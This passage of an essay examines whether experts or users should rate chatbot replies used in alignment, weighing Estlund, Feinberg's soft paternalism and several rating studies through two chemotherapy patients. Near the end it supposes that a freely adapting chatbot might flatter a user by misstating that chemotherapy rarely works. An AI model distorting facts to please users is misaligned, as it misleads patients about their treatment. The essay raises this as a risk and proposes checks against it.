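In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing what should be done does not by itself give anyone the right to decide it. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy and responds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he argues that reasonable people disagree about who has this ability. Even if one religion is true, that does not entitle its leaders to rule everyone who mistakenly doubts it. He concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude those of crazy or vicious people but include many that are wrong.

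The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test assumed the case for democracy instead of proving it. But Estlund's own defence of democracy also gives weight to reaching the right answer. He compares elections to jury trials, whose verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right. A coin flip would be just as fair, but it would not bind people in the same way. His argument therefore doesn't support following users' ratings merely because they come from users.

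It is also unclear whether the argument applies to a product. By authority, Estlund means the moral power to put people under an obligation, and a chatbot that recommends chemotherapy does not oblige Maria to have it. He contrasts politics with medicine, where a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, but a chatbot user seems closer to a patient because she can stop using it.

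Using a product isn't always consent, though. Estlund rejects John Locke's idea that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits, arguing that nobody can consent without realising it. Maria knows that she is asking a machine, but she probably doesn't know that oncologists' ratings taught it which replies to favour. If she doesn't, she cannot have agreed to let them speak for her. Estlund also allows that a person can come under an authority without consenting if refusing would be wrong, but Maria wrongs nobody by refusing to let oncologists decide what her months are worth.

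To decline, users also need an alternative. A hospital may give its patients only one chatbot, and a search engine may put an AI summary above the results whether or not anyone asked for it. Switching to another developer may not help much, since many developers hire the same kinds of professionals as raters. Maria is still much freer to decline than a citizen who dislikes a tax, but less free than a diner who dislikes a restaurant.

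Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, in which those who know most decide. They think the most promising objection to epistocratic approaches is that these approaches illegitimately coerce people, and they note that this depends on whether a model's training can really coerce its users. It is doubtful that advice coerces Maria, because she can ignore a recommendation or ask a nurse. Coercion is much more plausible when an insurer's system approves or rejects treatments according to what oncologists rated highly.

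Estlund's test can still help a developer choose which expert judgements to rely on. Almost everyone, including Maria, would accept that oncologists know how long the side effects last, but few people would accept that oncologists know better than she does how bad a month of exhaustion would be for her.

### Correcting ignorance and overruling values

Defenders of expert rating can say that it respects people as long as it corrects their ignorance and leaves their values alone. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called a similar position soft paternalism. It permits interfering with a choice that endangers only the chooser if the choice is not voluntary, for example because she has the facts wrong. It also permits holding her back for long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism would overrule voluntary choices too. Mill gives the classic example of soft paternalism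 in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

Ruth is like the man at the bridge. She wants more good months and is about to give one up by mistake, so an expert who marks down a reply that endorses her refusal is acting on Ruth's own wishes. Once Maria knows the facts, her refusal is voluntary, so soft paternalism gives nobody a right to overrule it.

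But soft paternalism does not fully justify expert rating. Once the man knows the bridge is unsafe, he may cross it if he still wants to. Expert raters choose before the user arrives, and she may never get the chance to decide for herself. A chatbot also nearly always has time to warn her. Ruth could decide after reading one sentence saying that the side effects usually last six months. Feinberg's view therefore strongly supports having experts check that the reply includes this sentence, but only weakly supports letting them choose what the reply recommends.

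Experts have a better claim to decide for a user who cannot take in a warning. The user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts might well prefer a reply that agreed. That preference would hardly be voluntary, and the facts might not be enough to correct it.

A weak point in this defence is that the experts usually decide which of a user's judgments reflect ignorance and which reflect values. An oncologist might say that Maria doesn't realise how well patients adjust to the side effects. He may be right, but he can tell her so or show her what former patients said. If she still values a bad month at a fifth of a good one, the developer should treat that as her view. This rule will sometimes leave people with choices they regret, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overrule Maria, who has to live through those months.

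### When users have to agree with a model's decisions

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that some decisions are good only if users agree with them. If a model decides which comments are toxic, for example, developers should train and test it on data that represent its users' preferences.

Their argument doesn't cover every task. Kraus and Kroll use a scale of three kinds of judgement. "Manifest" content is visible to anyone, such as how often a name appears in a document. "Latent pattern" content allows clear guidelines but some reasonable disagreement, such as over what an ambiguous photograph shows. "Latent projective" content requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, such as when judging whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement about manifest content is usually a mistake that developers should correct, while disagreement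 about projective content is information worth keeping.

High agreement among raters can even be a bad sign. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. They ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Oncologists trained on a detailed rubric could agree just as closely while rating replies in a way that few patients would recognise as reflecting their own preferences.

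Kraus and Kroll's case study shows how hard it is to give users a real say. They compared two filters meant to stop a workplace chatbot from answering inappropriate questions. Out of 7,795 questions, the stricter filter blocked 988 that the other let through. They then had 80 people, recruited online to resemble the chatbot's users, judge 50 of the disputed questions. The participants thought most of the 50 called for a subjective or value-based answer, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

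But the researchers didn't ask the participants whether the chatbot should refuse such questions. Somebody can agree that a question calls for an opinion and still want an answer. The participants also agreed only slightly with one another (an alpha of 0.21), and the researchers averaged their answers to choose one filter for everybody. The researchers therefore decided what the answers meant for the product, even though they had consulted people like its users.

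Experts who decide on behalf of users must also decide which users to represent. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of chatbot replies on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

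In the same study, training on every rater's answer reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's answer. This is a good argument for keeping raters' disagreement, but another language model, GPT-4o mini, measured the toxicity. Ali and colleagues trusted its scores because they matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time, so the measure of success still depended on experts.

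The worth of a bad month is clearly a projective judgement on Kraus and Kroll's scale, so developers should ask patients about it. They should also decide how much weight to give the answers of newly diagnosed patients and of those who have finished chemotherapy.

### Standards for a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends expert rating without assuming that experts' ratings are a proxy for users' preferences. It argues that labellers who compare two outputs are usually judging whether each is good of its kind, for example whether it is truthful or follows the instructions, rather than reporting which they would like to receive. The model should meet that standard, and the ratings are only evidence of what the standard requires. On this view, a physician who rates a reply makes no claim about what users want.

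The paper gives several reasons for not aiming at preferences. Preferences change over time and depend on other people. Some of these changes may come from learning, and a developer can then aim at informed preferences. But people also adapt to bad circumstances or deliberately take up new values, and in those cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. Some people also have no settled preference between two very different options.

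For general-purpose chatbots, the paper proposes a different target, the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make the most informed choice possible and stays neutral about which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and avoids harming others.

By this standard, a reply that tells Ruth and Maria whether to have chemotherapy is a poor one. A good reply would correct their mistake, explain that they would be accepting six bad months in order to live four months longer, and ask what those months mean to them. An oncologist who rated replies by this standard would give a reply no credit for recommending what he would choose himself.

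This view still leaves open who sets the standard. According to the paper, society has to decide collectively, and people with different values could negotiate norms that nobody could reasonably reject. Some norms are clear without a vote, such as that a good assistant shouldn't invent a drug interaction, but others are much less settled. The three psychiatrists who rated replies about mental health disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, and no profession has defined what a good chatbot does the way medicine has for doctors. Experts therefore have a stronger claim to apply a standard that others have accepted than to write one.

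The paper also suggests that developers might choose raters from among the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. For replies about chemotherapy, the raters would include people who have had it.

### Letting people judge which values are wiser

Users could also have a say in whose judgement counts. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a method that lets people with relevant experience gain influence without being appointed as experts. They recruited 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics, and asked each of them how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and somebody asking about the weapons used in the Capitol riot of January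 2021.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant. If a participant began with a slogan, the chatbot asked about their own choices and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which lists what a person who holds a particular value looks for. About 97% of the participants got a card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

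GPT-4 also wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If most of those asked about a story said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that score highly. Suppose many people judge value A wiser than value B, and a few judge D wiser than A. D then gets some credit for A's votes, whereas a simple count would put A first. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and following the chain of recommendations.

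To see whether the values of people with relevant experience ranked highest, the researchers looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, which the researchers called "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of these conversations. As they added more participants' votes, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

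About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. They rated the process higher than another group rated Collective Constitutional AI, a method in which the public proposes and votes on principles for a chatbot.

This is promising but weak evidence that the method finds expertise, because it concerns only one value and one question. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and a good story about the opposite move might have convinced readers just as well. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories could pass on the model's biases. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether users would prefer such a model.

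The participants also judged whether one value improved on another without knowing who had proposed it, so they never chose whom to defer to. This is harder for them than picking a trusted profession, but it avoids Estlund's problem of who counts as an expert, because a value gains influence only when other people recognise its merits.

A moral graph could settle how a chatbot should talk to Ruth and Maria. Former patients might contribute a value such as helping a patient work out what a good month would be for her, and others might judge it wiser than urging her to keep fighting. The graph would not settle whether either woman should have chemotherapy.

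### Dividing the work between experts and users

Developers don't have to choose between experts and users for every part of a rating. The work can be split in several ways.

| Arrangement | What experts do | What users do | What happens to Ruth and Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judge facts, users judge trade-offs | Check how long the side effects last and which symptoms are urgent | Say how much a bad month is worth | Both get correct facts, but a single recommendation follows the majority of patients |
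| Users ratify the rubric | Write the criteria and weights | Approve, change or remove them | Patients can remove a criterion that rewards recommending chemotherapy |
| Experts inform, users rate | Write a neutral summary of the facts | Rate replies after reading it | Raters like Ruth switch to the reply recommending treatment, and raters like Maria do not |
| Answers adapt to the individual | Set limits on facts and safety | Tell the chatbot their priorities | Ruth hears that treatment suits her, and Maria hears that it doesn't |

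Separating facts from trade-offs can be useful even if the same reply wins. Suppose 60 in 100 patients value a bad month at more than a third of a good one. A panel of oncologists with the values in the first table would favour the reply recommending chemotherapy, and so would most of the patients. But asking the patients would also show that the recommendation is wrong for 40 in 100 of them, which is a good reason to prefer a reply that recommends neither option.

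The difficult part is deciding what counts as danger. Maria's refusal shortens her life by four months on average, so an oncologist could reasonably mark a reply that supports it as harmful. Developers could avoid this problem by asking experts how likely and serious each outcome is, and asking patients whether the risk is worth taking.

Ratifying a rubric comes closest to consent because participants know what they are agreeing to, but this works only if the rubric is short and specific. HealthBench has far too many criteria for any group of patients to consider, but they could discuss the few dozen that apply to many conversations. Almost anyone could accept a vague statement such as "The AI should be fun", which won broad support in Collective Constitutional AI, without knowing what it would change. It would help to show people two replies and the score each would get. Experts seem to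 need this as much as users do, since the dietitians revised their criteria after reading real answers.

If experts explain the facts and users then do the rating, the developer can observe informed preferences instead of predicting them. This arrangement also fits soft paternalism best, since people learn the facts and then choose. It costs more than expert rating, and a specialist who writes the summary can pass on a preference for one treatment, as surgeons apparently did with some of their patients. If the developer pools the ratings, Maria will still get the majority's answer.

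Only a chatbot that adapts to each user can give Ruth and Maria different advice. The system in *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates a user's expertise from the wording of a question and how fluently the user types it, then adjusts the detail and terminology of the reply. Forty students asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. On a five-point scale, they rated ordinary replies at 3.71 and adapted ones at 4.36.

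The students reported their own expertise on each question, and the replies they rated were based on those reports, not on the system's estimates. The ratings are good evidence that people like replies suited to their knowledge, but they don't test how much people like replies based on the system's estimates. Adapting to knowledge also wouldn't distinguish Ruth from Maria, who know equally little about chemotherapy and differ only in what they value.

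A system could also try to guess users' values, for example from earlier conversations, but a hidden guess would again replace the user's judgement with somebody else's idea of it. Asking is better, and here the system need only ask whether the user would accept six months of exhaustion to live four months longer. The answer should change the recommendation but not the facts. People often rate flattery highly, so a chatbot that adapts freely might tell Maria that chemotherapy rarely works because she would like to hear it. Experts would be well placed to catch this by comparing the replies given to people with opposite priorities and checking that the facts match.
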